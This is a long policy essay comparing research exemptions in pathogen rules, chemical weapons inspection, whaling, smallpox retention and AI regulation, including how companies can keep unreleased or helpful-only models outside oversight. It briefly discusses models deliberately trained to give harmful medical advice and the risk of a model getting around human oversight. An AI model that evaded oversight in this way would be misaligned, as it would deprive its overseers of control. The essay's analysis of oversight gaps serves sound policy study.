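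Purely computational research is mostly outside the ban. A scientist may use federal money to build a model that designs new forms of a pathogen, unless a foreign institution or person on the government's list of concerns is involved. The rules apply once somebody proposes to make or modify the organism. That line makes sense if the main fear is a leak, because a virus on a computer can't infect anyone, but it makes less sense if the fear is that somebody else will follow the design. In 2022, the advisory board was already discussing software that could work out how to make a pathogen spread faster. The new policy leaves the matter to a group of officials who will monitor developments in artificial intelligence and biology. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called a month earlier for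 mandatory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, the step at which a design starts to become an organism.

The largest gap in the rules is private funding. The government can attach conditions to its grants, but it would need a new law to ban the research outright, according to the policy's first footnote. An institution that takes federal money for life sciences must check all its projects and report each year any dangerous or potentially dangerous ones with other funding, but it does not have to stop them. A company with no federal funding is "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures, and ignoring this may count against it if it later applies for federal money. A laboratory that loses a grant could therefore look for a foundation or a company to pay for the same experiment.

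The policy also regulates only experiments. It does not require laboratories to destroy strains they have already made, although separate federal rules control who may possess the most dangerous agents.

### Who checks the answer "no"?

Jay Bhattacharya, NIH's director, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that funding agencies would no longer review their own projects. This is true of projects that reach the review body, and it addresses a weakness of the 2017 framework. But the lead scientist still assesses the work first, and must state in writing, before applying for a grant, whether it is dangerous, potentially dangerous or neither. The scientist's institution certifies that assessment, and the funding agency then looks for cases that both have missed. Companies that build AI models often classify their own products in a similar way.

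A wrong "no" may therefore keep a project from reaching the review body. To discourage this, the body "may randomly review and audit up to 25% of all negative attestations annually". The audits are optional, so the body could carry out none and still comply. Even if it audited a full 25% at random, a scientist who gave one false answer a year would have about a 32% chance of going four years without any of those answers being audited. An auditor who did select a false answer would see only a description of the experiment written by the person who had called it safe.

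Auditing a full quarter of proposals would also take a lot of work. NIH alone receives more than 50,000 research grant applications a year, so auditors would have to check over 12,000, or fewer if they looked only at proposals close to being funded. It would make more sense to concentrate on projects that involve flu, coronaviruses and other likely causes of a pandemic. The policy lets agencies and the White House examine records in other ways, but the only audit figure it gives is for random checks.

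The penalties may matter more than the audits. An institution that breaks the rules can immediately lose its current federal funding and be barred from new life sciences funding for up to five years. A scientist who fails to recognise that an experiment has unexpectedly become dangerous risks the same penalties, even without lying. A scientist who does recognise it must stop immediately and notify the institution and the agency within 24 hours. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets private whistleblowers sue on the government's behalf and keep part of the money recovered. A technician who knows what happened in the laboratory could be a more effective check than an auditor reading the proposal.

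These penalties push researchers towards caution. A scientist who wrongly answers "no" could lose five years of funding, while one who wrongly answers "potential" faces paperwork and perhaps three months of review. The review body may therefore receive far more projects than the four that NIH referred under the old framework, and many of the new ones may be harmless. Some scientists will probably choose another subject to avoid the question.

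### Too broad or too loose?

Lipsitch, who has campaigned for tighter rules for more than a decade, says the policy could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive" (Reardon, 2026, *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*). Gronvall thinks it is meant to "put a chill" on all research related to infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) supports oversight but objects to the policy's broad definitions and high penalty. It also says the difference between dangerous and "potential" dangerous research is ambiguous, and the policy's text supports this complaint.

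Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather invest in safe facilities and training than prohibit the research, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. That would reduce accidents but wouldn't address the publication of results that others could misuse. Brenna Doran, an infection-control consultant quoted in Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), asks what gap another oversight committee would fill. One gap in the 2017 framework was that the institute that wanted to fund a project also decided whether anyone else would review it.

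The government argues that some experiments are too risky whatever researchers might learn from them, and that earlier rules did not include this principle. A flat ban also spares officials from having to compare a speculative benefit with a speculative catastrophe for every grant. The drafters gave up part of this advantage by making the ban depend on a forecast of harm to society and adding a footnote about weighing benefits.

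The objection that the policy is too loose applies mainly to research it doesn't cover. The ban would stop a federally funded university from using its grant to repeat the bird-flu experiments, but a company could still pay for them. The policy can be too loose and too strict at once, since it may cut off a tuberculosis laboratory's funding without restricting a private flu laboratory.

The "independent third-party review body" may also be less independent than its name implies. Funding agencies set it up, and government officials sit on it alongside outside experts. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, and the government must publish their names, which is an improvement on the anonymous reviewers of the 2017 framework. But the body only makes recommendations, and the policy does not state whether an agency may fund a project the body advises against.

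### What existed by December 2026

The agencies had 90 days to create the review body and 120 to issue guidance. If the days are counted from publication, as *Science* counted them, the body was due by 26 October and the guidance by late November. Both were due about a week earlier if the count starts from the date on the policy. Another passage in the policy allows 180 days for departments' guidance, so an agency could argue that it has until January 2027.

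By early December neither the White House nor NIH appeared to have announced that the review body existed or issued the guidance. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), suspended projects stay on hold until both are in place. The 40 projects that NIH suspended in 2025 were still waiting in September 2026, and it had paused at least several more since. Delaying the exception has the same effect on these projects as refusing it, without any reviewer having to give a reason.

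By January, each university that receives federal life sciences money must set up a review committee of at least five people, name an official contact and begin yearly training for its researchers.

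## Have inspections, courts or outside experts kept any research exemption within bounds?

Outsiders have been checking some older research exemptions for decades. International inspectors visit the laboratories that make nerve agents for defence research, and a World Health Organization (WHO) committee reviews every experiment on the last known smallpox virus. In 2014 a court ruled on Japan's scientific whaling, which the Japanese government had licensed for 27 years. It is too early to judge the new American review body for pathogen research.

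### Nerve agents under inspection

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines its permitted purposes more tightly than the biological treaty does. For example, it requires protective work to be "directly related" to protection against toxic chemicals or chemical weapons. But most of the restraint comes from the detailed rules for Schedule 1, its list of the most dangerous agents, as set out on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site.

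The one-tonne ceiling applies both to what a state holds at any time and to what it acquires in a year, so a state can't use several tonnes a year by consuming each batch quickly. Besides its main production facility, a state may make up to 10 kilograms a year for protective purposes at one other site. Further laboratories may each make up to 10 kilograms a year for research or medicine. At the main facility, the larger reaction vessels may hold no more than 500 litres in total, and the production lines must not be set up to run continuously. These limits make the facility hard to convert to weapons production.

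A state must tell the inspectors about a new facility at least 180 days before it opens and provide a list of equipment and detailed diagrams. It must give the same notice of later changes. Every year it reports how much of each chemical the main facility made and used, what the chemical was used for, and the largest amount stored at any time. Reporting the largest amount prevents a holder from hiding a large stock by running it down just before the year-end count. The state also forecasts the coming year's production, so inspectors can compare the plan with the result. Nobody can make that comparison for most retained landmines, because the permitted "minimum number" has no set figure.

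Member countries may transfer these chemicals only to one another, with 30 days' notice, and the recipient may not pass them on to a third country. The treaty relaxes the notice period for small diagnostic shipments of saxitoxin, the shellfish toxin of which the CIA kept 11 grams in its storeroom. A hospital supplier can send up to 5 milligrams and notify the inspectors the same day.

Inspectors at the main facility check that the state has declared its quantities correctly and stayed under a tonne. At the smaller declared sites, they also check that the amounts fit the declared purpose and that nobody has diverted any. Inspectors can check these things fairly well with visits and instruments, because production uses up ingredients and leaves residues. But they can't tell what a government intends to do with the knowledge it gains, or whether it has a laboratory elsewhere.

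### What the inspectors missed

In September 2017 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the inspections, confirmed that Russia had destroyed all the chemical weapons it had declared. Less than six months later, somebody tried to kill the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal in Salisbury, England, with a Novichok, a type of nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russian military intelligence, and Russia denied it.

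Novichoks were not on Schedule 1 at the time, so the ceiling and the special declarations did not cover them, although the treaty already banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon. Members agreed in 2019 to add them, and OPCW (2020) explained to member states that the existing duties to declare Schedule 1 chemicals and facilities would apply to the additions. Honest states that had overlooked such chemicals lost an excuse for not declaring them, but the change will not make a government declare a chemical it is hiding for use in murder.

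The Salisbury attack also showed why states want the exemption. Scientists at Porton Down, the British defence laboratory, identified the poison within days, which a laboratory with no experience of nerve agents would have struggled to do. Russian officials then suggested that the poison might have come from Britain's own stocks. Inspection of declared stocks gives a government some answer to such an accusation, but the governments that Cuba and Russia accused in the biological disputes had no such inspections to cite.

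Syria evaded the system on a larger scale. It joined the treaty in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. In 2015 diplomats told Reuters that inspectors had found traces of the nerve agents sarin and VX at a military research site where Syria had declared neither. In 2017 a sarin attack killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and a joint UN-OPCW investigation held the Syrian government responsible.

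Both failures involved hidden weapons. There is no public case of a state diverting nerve agent from a research facility that inspectors regularly visited. The visits may deter diversion, or cheats may prefer sites that inspectors don't know about. To address hidden sites, the treaty lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. No member is known to have done so, presumably because an accuser who finds nothing looks foolish and can expect a demand in return.

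### A licence to catch whales

The 1946 whaling convention gives governments far more discretion over its research exemption. Under Article VIII, a government may permit its own nationals to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research", with whatever limit on numbers it "thinks fit". Whales caught this way are exempt from the convention's other rules. A scientific committee can comment on a permit in advance but can't refuse it. The article also allows the permit holder to sell the meat.

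In 1982 the members of the International Whaling Commission voted to stop commercial whaling. Japan objected, withdrew its objection in 1986, and began a research hunt in the Antarctic the following season. The programme, JARPA, killed more than 6,700 minke whales in 18 years. Its successor, JARPA II, started in November 2005, more than a year before the Commission's scientific committee held its final review of JARPA. The new plan called for killing about 850 minke whales, 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks every year, with no end date.

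Australia sued in 2010, arguing that this was not scientific research in the convention's sense. According to the summary of the judgment, the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), the judges held that the purpose of a hunt "cannot depend simply on that State's perception" and split the issue into two questions.

The International Court of Justice first asked whether JARPA II, Japan's Antarctic whaling programme, involved scientific research. Australia wanted the court to require achievable objectives, appropriate methods, peer review and no harm to whale stocks. The judges declined because these criteria largely reflected one expert's view of good science, not the meaning of the treaty's words. They did not offer another definition, and accepted that the programme's activities were broadly scientific.

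The harder question was whether Japan killed the whales "for purposes of" that research. The court asked whether the programme's design and implementation were reasonable in relation to its stated objectives. It did not judge the merit of those objectives or require the best possible design, and the private motives of individual officials did not matter. A government could have several motives and could use meat sales to fund the science, but the research aims alone had to justify the number of whales killed.

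Under this test, judges can mostly compare a programme with its own plans, without having to determine motives or settle disputes in marine biology. A regulator could likewise compare what a company does with a dangerous AI model it keeps against the company's own plans.

### How Japan's figures failed the test

The court accepted that researchers could not obtain some of the data without killing whales. But it found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer by relying more on tissue samples from living animals, satellite tags and sighting surveys. The whaling commission's guidelines called for attention to such methods, and Australia's experts described 20 years of progress in them.

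Japan had roughly doubled the minke whale target between the two programmes, although their subjects, aims and methods overlapped considerably. Experts called by both sides agreed that Japan had not been transparent about how it arrived at the new target. By Japan's own calculations, the samples of fin and humpback whales were too small to yield the information it wanted.

The actual catches further weakened Japan's case. The fleet killed 853 minke whales in the first season, about 450 in each of several later ones, and only 103 in 2012–13. It killed 18 fin whales in seven seasons and no humpbacks, though Japan kept issuing permits for humpbacks every year. Political and logistical problems caused much of the shortfall, and protest ships disrupted several hunts.

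Japan maintained that it could still get meaningful results from far fewer whales than its target of 850. That may have been true, but then the target was too high. If the smaller catch was not enough, Japan should have redesigned the research. It changed neither its aims nor its targets.

By the time of the judgment, JARPA II had killed about 3,600 minke whales. Japan could point to only two peer-reviewed papers from the programme. Both used data from whales caught during the feasibility study, and neither addressed the programme's objectives. The court also noted that the programme had no end date and had cooperated little with other researchers.

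Any one of these faults might appear in an honest research programme, since plenty of scientists miss their targets and publish less than they promised, but the court relied on the combination. It ruled by twelve votes to four that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research, and ordered Japan to revoke them and issue no more under the programme. Judge Hisashi Owada dissented over the majority's method and the basic character of the convention. He described a divide between those who read the convention in the light of changed attitudes to whales and those who still see it as an agreement for managing a fishery. But the majority had said it favoured neither a restrictive nor an expansive reading of Article VIII, and its findings depend much more on Japan's arithmetic than on attitudes to whales.

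The court also found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had followed the convention's procedure for permits by submitting its plan for scientific review with the required information. So Japan had complied with the reporting rules for more than eight years while running an unlawful hunt.

### Japan leaves the convention

Payne (2014) pointed out in *Australia v. Japan* that the ruling did not affect Japan's hunt in the North Pacific or rule out new research permits. Japan killed no whales in the Antarctic the following season. In October 2015 it stopped accepting the court's jurisdiction over disputes about the living resources of the sea. Its fleet returned to the Antarctic that December under a new 12-year programme.

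Japan's new plan set a target of 333 minke whales a year, about 60% below the old target but more than three times the catch of 2012–13. An expert panel of the whaling commission had already said Japan had not shown that it needed to kill whales for this research. The fleet nevertheless killed exactly 333 in each of the next four seasons.

Japan had evidently learned from the judgment, since its new programme had an end date and its catches matched the plan. A test that treats a gap between planned and actual use as a warning sign can also give the exemption holder a reason to use its whole allowance. A rule that cut each country's stock of training mines based on recent use could have the same effect, because an army could protect its stock by blowing up more mines.

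In September 2018 the whaling commission rejected a Japanese proposal to allow commercial whaling again. Japan announced in December that it would leave the convention, and it left on 30 June 2019. The next day its ships began hunting commercially in Japanese waters. Japan also ended its Antarctic hunt.

Australia therefore got what it had wanted in the Antarctic, though five years late and without Japan's agreement on the principle. The ruling probably helped by making a research hunt there harder to defend, but Japanese demand for whale meat had also been falling for decades and the voyages were expensive. The convention no longer bound one of the main whaling nations. Japan had left after outsiders narrowed an exemption it had used for decades, whereas Finland had to leave the mine treaty because no exemption covered what it wanted to do.

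### The last smallpox virus

Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the 20th century (Asher, 2026, *6 forgotten smallpox samples have been found in a US lab*). The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. When WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, its experts recommended keeping the virus only at approved centres and asked all other laboratories to destroy their samples or hand them over. The two approved centres were the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta and an institute in Moscow (Moss and Smith, 2021, *Research with variola virus after smallpox eradication*). The Russian collection later moved to Vector, a laboratory in Siberia. According to WHO, all known stocks were in the United States and Russia by the mid-1980s.

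Scientists at either centre must apply to WHO before they work with live smallpox virus. An advisory committee, or a smaller group of specialists, debates each proposal. WHO then refuses permission or grants it for a set period and purpose. The scientists report their results to the committee every year and must ask for an extension if they have not finished. In 2018 the committee assessed ten continuing projects and WHO approved them all, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019). WHO also forbids genetic engineering of the virus and attempts to make live virus from DNA. Other laboratories may not hold more than 20% of the virus's genome.

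Governments banned genetic engineering of the smallpox virus because the committee had been prepared to allow some of it. Miller's *7 recommendations on smallpox* reported that the committee had recommended letting the two centres insert a fluorescent marker gene to help test drugs. It also wanted to let laboratories around the world work with fragments of up to a fifth of the genome. In 2005 governments reacted with "grave concern" to American plans to engineer the virus, according to *Smallpox eradication*, a briefing by the People's Health Movement, a campaign network. Two years later the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, banned such experiments (Lim, 2007, *WHA AGREES ON “MAJOR REVIEW” OF SMALLPOX VIRUS RESEARCH*). The governments that stopped this part of the research had less interest in its results than the specialists on the committee who had agreed to widen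 it.

WHO is also supposed to inspect both centres every two years. WHO's *Variola virus repository safety inspections* shows that inspectors did not visit Vector between February 2019 and October 2023, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic and the first 19 months of Russia's full-scale war in Ukraine. Inspectors usually come after a laboratory has shut down and decontaminated its rooms for yearly maintenance, so they can enter areas that would otherwise be hard to reach but rarely see anyone handling live virus. They judge safety and security, while the advisory committee judges whether the research is needed.

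### Thirty years of temporary retention

In 1994 an earlier WHO committee recommended destroying the remaining virus. The Assembly agreed, and has been postponing the date ever since.

| Year | The Assembly's decision |
|---|---|
| 1996 | Set destruction for June 1999 |
| 1999 | Kept the virus until 2002 at the latest, so that scientists could finish essential research |
| 2002 | Extended the "temporary" retention without a new date |
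| 2007 | Ordered a major review of the research in 2010 |
| 2011 | Reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed, again without a date |
| 2016 | Asked for a new review of research needs, for discussion in 2019 |
| 2024 | Endorsed continued retention, with a review by 2029 |

The wording of the 2002 decision helps to explain the delay. In the World Health Assembly's *Smallpox eradication*, members promised to propose a new date for destroying the virus when research results "allow consensus to be reached". The United States and Russia, which hold the virus, have both resisted setting a date. There is no consensus without them, so they can keep the virus as long as they continue to object.

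Scientists have also found new reasons to keep working with live smallpox virus. In 1999 the aims were better tests, safer vaccines and antiviral drugs. By 2018 most of the committee thought further vaccine development did not need live virus, beyond studies already approved, and members were divided over whether work on tests did. Most thought drug development still needed it. The United States had just approved tecovirimat, the first smallpox drug, and the committee wanted a second drug that worked differently.

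American regulators approved the smallpox drug brincidofovir in 2021. It interferes with the copying of viral DNA, while tecovirimat stops the virus from spreading between cells. But the committee still considered live smallpox virus essential in 2023, and said that developing more antivirals was "not a short-term task", according to WHO's report to its executive board. In 2024 the committee noted that, in rare cases, patients on long treatment for mpox, a related disease, had developed resistance to tecovirimat. It recommended work on further drugs but advised using as little live virus as possible in tests, according to WHO's 2025 progress report.

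This resembles drift, because the holders have kept the virus decades longer than the Assembly intended, and research that began with smallpox now also serves mpox. But governments debated each delay, WHO published the committee's reasons, and some of the work has been useful. Drug resistance is a real problem that planners in 1999 could not have assessed. The exemption's weakness is its criterion, since researchers can nearly always name one more drug worth having.

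### Destroy it or keep it?

Some smallpox experts have supported destroying the remaining virus stocks. The Independent reported in 2014 that Donald Henderson, who had led the eradication campaign, wanted to "destroy the virus and be done with it". Geoffrey Smith, then chair of WHO's advisory committee, also personally favoured destruction. *Remaining Questions about Clinical Variola Major* (2011) argues that scientists had largely completed the approved research. It also argues that if the official stocks were gone, any new outbreak would have to be deliberate, and rogue states could no longer cite American and Russian stocks to justify their own.

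The claim about outbreaks is too strong, because a forgotten sample could also cause one. The argument about justification is more convincing. A government that keeps smallpox for defence can't easily object when another government gives the same reason.

Damon, Damaso and McFadden argue in *Are We There Yet?* (2014) that significant gaps remain in the research. Damon ran the poxvirus branch at the CDC, one of the two institutions that hold smallpox virus, so she had a professional interest in that conclusion. But the research is difficult, because smallpox infects only humans in nature and researchers can't give people the disease to test a drug. Meyer, Ehmann and Smith write in *Smallpox in the Post-Eradication Era* (2020) that tecovirimat was the first drug for human use licensed entirely on animal evidence of its effectiveness. Tests against several related viruses provided part of that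 evidence, and tests against smallpox itself in monkeys gave regulators some assurance that the drug would work against it.

Both sides also cite synthetic biology. Scientists have rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from manufactured DNA, and the genetic sequences of about 50 smallpox samples are public. *Smallpox, Monkeypox and Other Human Orthopoxvirus Infections* concludes that destroying the official stocks would be pointless, because somebody could rebuild the virus or might have secretly kept some. But the ability to rebuild it also weakens the case for keeping the stocks, because scientists would not have to depend on them in a future emergency. Rebuilding the virus would, however, require a change to WHO's rules, alarm other governments and take time during an outbreak.

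Destruction would mainly remove the danger of an accident or theft at the two centres. That danger is probably small in any one year, but it recurs every year, while further research becomes less useful as better drugs and vaccines become available. It would therefore be better to set a fixed date for destruction and require the holders to justify any extension than to wait for everyone to agree that research is complete.

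### The forgotten vials

In June 2014, staff found 16 old vials, labelled as smallpox or suspected of containing it, in a cold room on NIH's campus in Maryland. WHO reports that six contained live virus, including three known strains and one previously unrecorded strain. The CDC tested and sequenced the samples, then destroyed them in front of WHO staff and other witnesses. The same year, witnesses watched South Africa destroy fragments of smallpox DNA it had kept.

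The vials had apparently been in storage for about 60 years, and nobody seems to have hidden them on purpose. Inspectors visited only the two official centres, so they could not have found vials on a campus that had no permission to hold the virus. WHO had believed for three decades that all known stocks were in two places, because nobody knew about these vials.

### Inspection after the American exit

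The United States completed its withdrawal from WHO on 22 January 2026, according to the CDC's *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (2026). WHO inspectors still visited the CDC, which holds half the world's official smallpox stock, from 27 April to 1 May, as planned. WHO (2026) reports that they found nothing needing immediate correction but asked for a plan to deal with lesser issues. They had inspected Vector, the other official centre, the previous November. Both centres still held the virus in August 2026, and the Assembly does not have to return to the subject until 2029.

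The American decision to admit the inspectors is encouraging, but it was voluntary. WHO cannot enter a laboratory if the government refuses, and the United States no longer has a vote in the World Health Assembly, which sets the inspectors' mandate.

### What worked, and at what price

Nerve agent inspectors have the advantage of a physical stock to count at a known site. Governments have to let foreign inspectors into their defence laboratories and plan changes six months ahead, which could delay urgent work on a new threat. That burden is modest for a stock that few people need, but it would be greater for a technology that changes every month.

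Unlike the scientific committee, the whaling court could overrule the government that issued the permits. Its test worked because Japan had published targets, catches and objectives that the judges could compare. But the case took almost four years, and the hunt continued during that time. The case reached the court only because both countries had accepted the court's jurisdiction in advance. Japan later withdrew that acceptance for such disputes, without legal penalty.

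The most useful feature of the smallpox exemption is that scientists need permission before each project, for a stated purpose and a limited time. They accept delay and a good deal of paperwork in exchange for access. Other countries have given up their own samples and must trust two rival governments to keep theirs safe and share the resulting drugs. There has been no deadline for destroying the collection itself since 2002.

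## Which AI laws and treaty proposals exempt research?

Smallpox researchers need permission for each project because almost nobody may hold the virus. AI developers face no comparable ban. As of December 2026, neither the European Union's AI Act nor any American state law on the most capable models forbids a company from keeping a general-purpose model because it is dangerous. The laws in California, New York and Illinois are built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the American think tank AEI.

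Britain has come closer to banning possession, though only for one narrow kind of model. The government proposed in its Crime and Policing Bill of 2025 to make it an offence to possess an AI tool designed to generate images of child sexual abuse. It later added an exemption so that approved developers and child-protection groups could test whether ordinary models will produce such images.

Elsewhere, AI exemptions mostly release the holder from duties. An army that can't rely on the training exception has to destroy its mines, but a developer whose model falls outside a research exemption may keep the model but must do more testing and documentation. Some rules don't need a research exemption because they apply only to services offered to the public. China's 2023 measures on generative AI exclude organisations that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public, so they don't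 apply to a company's internal model, whatever its purpose.

### The EU's two research clauses

Article 2(6) of the AI Act excludes systems and models developed and put into use for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on any system or model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service, but it does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. A developer puts a system into service when it first supplies it to a user or "for own use". The Article 2(6) exemption can therefore last as long as the model does, while the Article 2(8) exemption ends when somebody starts using the system or model.

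The Act does not state clearly whether it covers a model that never leaves the company. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, argues that it usually does. The words "for own use" largely support this reading for AI systems, meaning models together with the software and tools around them. The argument is harder to make for models on their own, because the Act applies to general-purpose models only once the developer has placed them on the market. Its definition of such models also excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before then.

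Pistillo's answer relies on the Act's Recital 97, under which a developer that builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service counts as having placed the model on the market. Staff seldom get much use out of a bare model, so they connect it to the company's code and let it run programs. On this reading, those connections bring the model under the Act.

But the same recital contains companies' best counterargument, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. Under the recital, a developer's obligations should not apply when it uses its own model for "purely internal processes that are not essential" for providing a product or service to others, provided that people's rights are unaffected. A company could try to describe its AI research assistant that way, but the description would fit a model that sorts office mail much better than one that writes training code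 for the next commercial release.

### Borrowing a definition from chemicals law

The Act treats scientific research differently from "product-oriented" research but defines neither. Pistillo therefore turns to REACH, the EU's main regulation on chemicals, which draws a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research means experiments "under controlled conditions" using less than a tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research means developing a product or further developing a substance, for example by testing a production process in a pilot plant.

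Pistillo takes two tests from this, scale and purpose. Model organisms pass both, as do many models built to find out how neural networks work. For example, OpenAI trained models similar to its long-outdated GPT-2 and forced most of their weights to zero to make their computations easier for researchers to follow. Fixing weaknesses in a current product or using the company's chips more efficiently would be product-oriented.

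Scale doesn't work well as a test of whether a project is scientific research. About 3,000 people signed one of the papers announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson, and their work was research, not product development. REACH measures scale in tonnes, but the AI Act's research clause has no unit for it. A small model can also be dangerous if somebody has trained it on the wrong data.

The EU's data protection law, by contrast, interprets scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and doesn't mention scale. A court that followed this approach might exempt a good deal of commercial AI research. The chemicals comparison seems better suited to a safety law, because controlled conditions, unlike a company's good faith about its purpose, are a reason to regulate an experiment more lightly. But the AI Act doesn't require a court to use either comparison.

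Purpose is also hard to rely on, because research done for one purpose can later be used for another. A team may study a new way for models to learn out of curiosity, and the company may then use it in its next product. Pistillo concedes that purpose alone may leave the distinction unclear.

Article 2(6) of the EU AI Act exempts a model only if its developer both made it for research and put it into service for research. Recital 109 refers to people who "develop or use" models for research, which would let a company take a commercial model, use it only for science and claim the exemption. Pistillo rejects this reading, citing EU court rulings that a recital can't override an article. The exemption is less clear when a company puts a general-purpose model inside a system built only for research. The article covers "systems or AI models", so the system might be exempt even if the model is not.

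### Two models under the Act

Suppose a company with an office in Paris follows Turner and colleagues and trains a half-billion-parameter model to give harmful medical advice. The model runs on one isolated machine, five people have access, and nobody plans to sell it or build anything with it. The company made the model for science and uses it only for that, so Article 2(6) applies on almost any reading.

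A year later, another team uses the flawed model to produce thousands of bad answers for training the safety filter of a commercial chatbot. This is product development, even though it may well make the chatbot safer, so scientific research is no longer the model's sole purpose. On Pistillo's reading, the exemption has lapsed. The company may not notice, since the Act does not require the company to record the model's original purpose.

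The same company is also training its most capable model yet. Article 2(8) probably covers the training and testing, although Pistillo notes that it is unclear exactly which activities the clause includes. The company then gives the model access to its code and lets staff in Paris use it to design and train a successor, which puts the model into service for the company's own use. This use fails the purpose test because the successor is a product, and it would also fail any test of laboratory scale. Pistillo would apply the Act from that day, months before the public hears of the model.

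The company's lawyers would probably answer that this is all still development and that the model has not reached the market in any ordinary sense. That is a fair reading of "market", and Pistillo admits some doubt about stretching the phrase. But if the lawyers are right, a company could keep its most capable model outside the Act's duties for years by always using it to develop the next one.

Moving the work to California would not necessarily put it outside the Act, which also covers foreign developers when people use a system's output in the EU. If the system writes training code for its successor, sending that code to the Paris office could be enough for the Act to apply. A company that had no European staff and shared nothing with Europe would be outside the Act until it released something there.

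If the Act does apply, the company can keep both models, but it would have to assess and reduce the larger model's risks and document what it had done.

### Defence and national security

The AI Act's exclusion for defence is broader than its exemption for research. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not apply to AI systems that are marketed, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army, a private contractor or anyone else. Lawmakers could exclude these systems without deciding that they were safe, largely because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member states.

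The word "exclusively" limits the clause. The Act applies to a system that also serves civilian or police purposes, and to a military system once somebody starts using it for civilian work. The clause refers only to systems, so a developer could arguably still have duties for a general-purpose model that it supplies to both a defence ministry and the public.

Defence laboratories that work with germs must comply with the Biological Weapons Convention, though governments struggle to verify that they do. But the AI Act does not require a defence laboratory's work to have a protective purpose. A ministry could keep a model that finds flaws in other countries' power grids without having to call it defensive.

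### American laws on models nobody has released

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. The Illinois law starts in 2027, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce it, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The act covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heavier duties fall on developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, as Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026) explains.

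These thresholds exempt much of what a research exemption would. A university laboratory's model organism is far too small to meet them. But a young company with a huge model and little revenue also escapes the heavier duties, even if it has no interest in research.

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares how these laws treat internal use. The California and New York laws both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a developer must publish a transparency report only when it releases the model. California's definition excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation. This exemption is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid outside testing.

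Both laws also require large developers to publish a framework that covers catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. Developers must review their assessments before using a model "extensively internally" and regularly send officials confidential summaries.

Neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the hours of use or how much the company depends on the results. When use of a helpful-only model spreads from a month of red-teaming to everyday engineering, it becomes extensive at some point, but neither the company nor the regulator can tell from the laws when that happens.

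The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a federal bill introduced in September 2025, looks stricter, but its main sanction would have little effect on a company that planned to keep its model in-house. The bill would require developers of advanced systems "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" to hand over code, training data and weights when the Department of Energy asks. Kwon and Casper think this would arguably include a company that uses a model only to automate its own research. But the main sanction is a ban on deployment without compliance, and the bill defines deployment as letting the system out of the developer's custody.

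Kwon and Casper also found that the laws suit products with fixed versions better than internal systems that change daily. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on internal code and connecting it to new tools. The company decides whether those changes together make it a new model that needs new disclosures, and it can judge each change too small to require them.

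Kwon and Casper's other main finding is that a regulator generally has to show that a law covers a model before demanding details about it, but needs some of those details to show that the law applies. New York's register of developers will help officials find the companies, but not the models they use internally. Kwon and Casper analyzed the law as of January 2026, when California's had only just taken effect and New York's had not, so they identified ways companies could escape oversight but did not show that any company had done so.

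A 2026 US order covers government access to frontier models before release. Early access is useful because the developer can still change the safeguards or withhold the model if officials find something alarming. But access does not by itself limit what a developer may keep, and if access depends on a planned release, officials may never see a model that the company never planned to release.

### What companies allow themselves

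Because the law leaves so much to developers, their own safety frameworks matter. Frameworks from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each include a threshold for models that can speed up or automate AI research. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's threshold as including the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher". A company whose model reaches such a threshold generally has to strengthen its safeguards but can still keep the model.

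OpenAI's April 2025 framework requires sufficient safeguards before the company releases a model at the "High" level. At the "Critical" level, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release. This at least accounts for the danger an unreleased model can pose, but OpenAI may keep developing and using such a model if its safeguards are adequate.

Anthropic's policy of May 2025 promised to delete a dangerous model's weights if the company could not secure them adequately, even with interim measures. This is the closest any of these documents comes to the destruction duty in a weapons treaty. The company itself would decide whether its security was adequate, and it said it should rarely have to delete weights.

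None of this prevents companies from keeping helpful-only versions of their models, which never refuse requests. Kwon and Casper report that companies often use these versions internally for research and development. The thresholds depend on what a model can do, and a helpful-only version has roughly the same abilities as the one on sale. It therefore need not cross any new threshold, although it is easier to misuse.

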